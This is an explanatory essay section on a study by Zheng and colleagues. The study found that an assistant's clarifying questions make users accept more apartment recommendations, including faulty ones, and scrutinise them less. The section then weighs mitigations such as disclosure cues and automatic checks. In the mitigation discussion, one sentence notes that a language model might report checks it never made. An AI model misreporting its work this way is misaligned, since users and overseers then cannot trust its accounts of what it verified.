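People who answered questions accepted significantly more answers, including faulty ones, and spent significantly less time reviewing them (p < 0.05). They spent less time even when the answer was correct (53 seconds against 76), so finding fewer errors doesn't fully explain the shorter reviews. The evidence that they missed more errors is weaker, since none of the last three differences in the table is significant. Zheng and colleagues think these effects may be real but too small for a study of this size to detect. The p-values for the acceptance results are only slightly below 0.05, so those results need replication.

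Acceptance rose by 15 points for correct answers and 13 points for faulty ones. The questions therefore made people more accepting in general, without noticeably reducing their ability to tell good answers from bad. Some of the increase was justified because the answers fitted people's tastes better, as requests for a change based on personal preference fell from 19% of answers to 11%.

Whether the overall effect is harmful depends partly on how often the assistant is wrong. If one answer in ten were faulty and the same differences held, people would accept about 13 or 14 more good answers and one more faulty one for every 100 answers. Each extra good answer they accept saves a follow-up message, but the faulty one could commit someone to a rent they can't afford.

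The location of the error made a larger difference. Among people who had answered questions, 60% accepted an answer with an error in a part the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when the error was in the other part (p = 0.019). They also named the error less often when it was in a part the assistant had asked about (23% against 37%, p = 0.019). This comparison is more convincing because the same people saw both kinds of error, and every error appeared equally often in each position. People who had answered no questions accepted faulty answers 39% of the time, which is close to the 43%, so most of the extra acceptance involved errors in the parts the assistant had asked about.

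Participants didn't always act on the problems they noticed. At the end of the experiment, the researchers explained each error and asked participants whether they had noticed it at the time. Those who said they had noticed the error still accepted the faulty paragraph 24% of the time. Those who said they had only suspected a problem accepted it 90% of the time, compared with 92% for those who had noticed nothing. A vague suspicion seems to have had almost no influence on what people did, though hindsight may have affected these reports.

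### Why people may check less

Zheng and colleagues' main explanation comes from research on conversation. When one person asks a question, hears the answer and acknowledges it, both can treat the matter as understood and move on. Something similar may happen when a user asks an assistant for more room and it offers a large apartment. The choice can then feel settled, although nobody has checked the cost.

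The participants' ratings fit this explanation. On a seven-point scale, people who had answered questions rated the assistant higher on understanding what mattered to them (5.4 against 4.9), were more satisfied (5.3 against 4.9), and felt less need to double-check the answers (5.1 against 5.7). They also reported having fewer requirements and preferences to keep track of, although the scenarios listed the same requirements for everyone. But they did not trust the assistant significantly more. They seem to have thought that this task was closer to finished, not that the assistant was more reliable in general.

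The results could also be due to the recommendations fitting better. In the parts the assistant had asked about, the recommendation always matched the person's stated preference, while in the other part it matched only by chance. People may examine a recommendation less closely when they like it, whether or not anyone asked them a question. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, but a further study could by giving some people recommendations that match preferences the assistant already had on file. People may also have read faster because the questions had introduced the options, but that wouldn't explain why they accepted more errors in the parts the assistant had asked about.

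A user can therefore make the same mistake as a tool that treats an unfinished model as finished. An apartment hunter who has answered "A or C?" and "B or C?" may assume that the recommendation of B accounts for everything important, including damp. Zheng and colleagues tested only errors that broke a requirement shown on the screen. An error involving a preference that nobody has mentioned would probably be even harder to catch, since the user would have no list to check the recommendation against.

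Other features of the experiment limit how far the results apply. Participants were judging imaginary decisions, and someone about to sign a lease would probably check more carefully. The researchers offered participants a £0.20 bonus for careful answers but didn't mention errors. Two thirds of the assistant's answers were faulty, a rate that would soon put people off a real assistant. The errors were also ones people can find. In a pilot study with 21 people, six identified a broken requirement but only one identified a factual error, so the researchers left factual errors out. The assistant always asked two questions with two choices each, and people rated their usefulness close to 8 out of 10. Irrelevant questions might make people more suspicious instead.

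### Keeping users alert

An assistant could tell the user what it hasn't asked or checked. In the Chicago example, it might add, "I chose this apartment because you wanted more room. I haven't compared the total monthly cost with your limit." Zheng and colleagues suggest cues like this but haven't tested them. They warn that simply marking a topic as "covered" could make people check it even less. The cue also has to be accurate. A tool with an explicit model can list the criteria it used, but a language model might report checks it didn't make.

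The assistant could instead do more of the checking itself, especially in the parts it has asked about, where users are least likely to report errors. A simple program could add $105 to $1,490 and compare the result with $1,550. Such a check doesn't depend on the user's attention, but it works only for requirements that someone has stated, so it wouldn't reveal that the user cares about damp. Zheng and colleagues propose such checks but don't test whether they make up for the user's reduced scrutiny.

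Another approach is to make users stop and think, for example by asking them to check the recommendation against each requirement before accepting it. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which prompts like this reduced overreliance on AI advice, although people liked them less. They did not test such a prompt themselves, so its effect after clarifying questions is unknown. Links to sources are less promising for this kind of error. Every paragraph in the experiment had one, but the facts in the faulty paragraphs were accurate, and the mistake was recommending something that didn't meet the user's requirements.

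FlatFinder's suggestions have the most direct evidence of improving people's final choices. A suggestion shows the user an apartment they might prefer for a reason they haven't mentioned, which draws attention to a gap in the model. An assistant that had asked about space and viewing times could recommend one apartment and show another that costs slightly more but has a better lease. But Viappiani and colleagues tested suggestions on people who were already critiquing apartments themselves. People who have just answered an assistant's questions and feel it understands them may be less inclined to look at the alternative.
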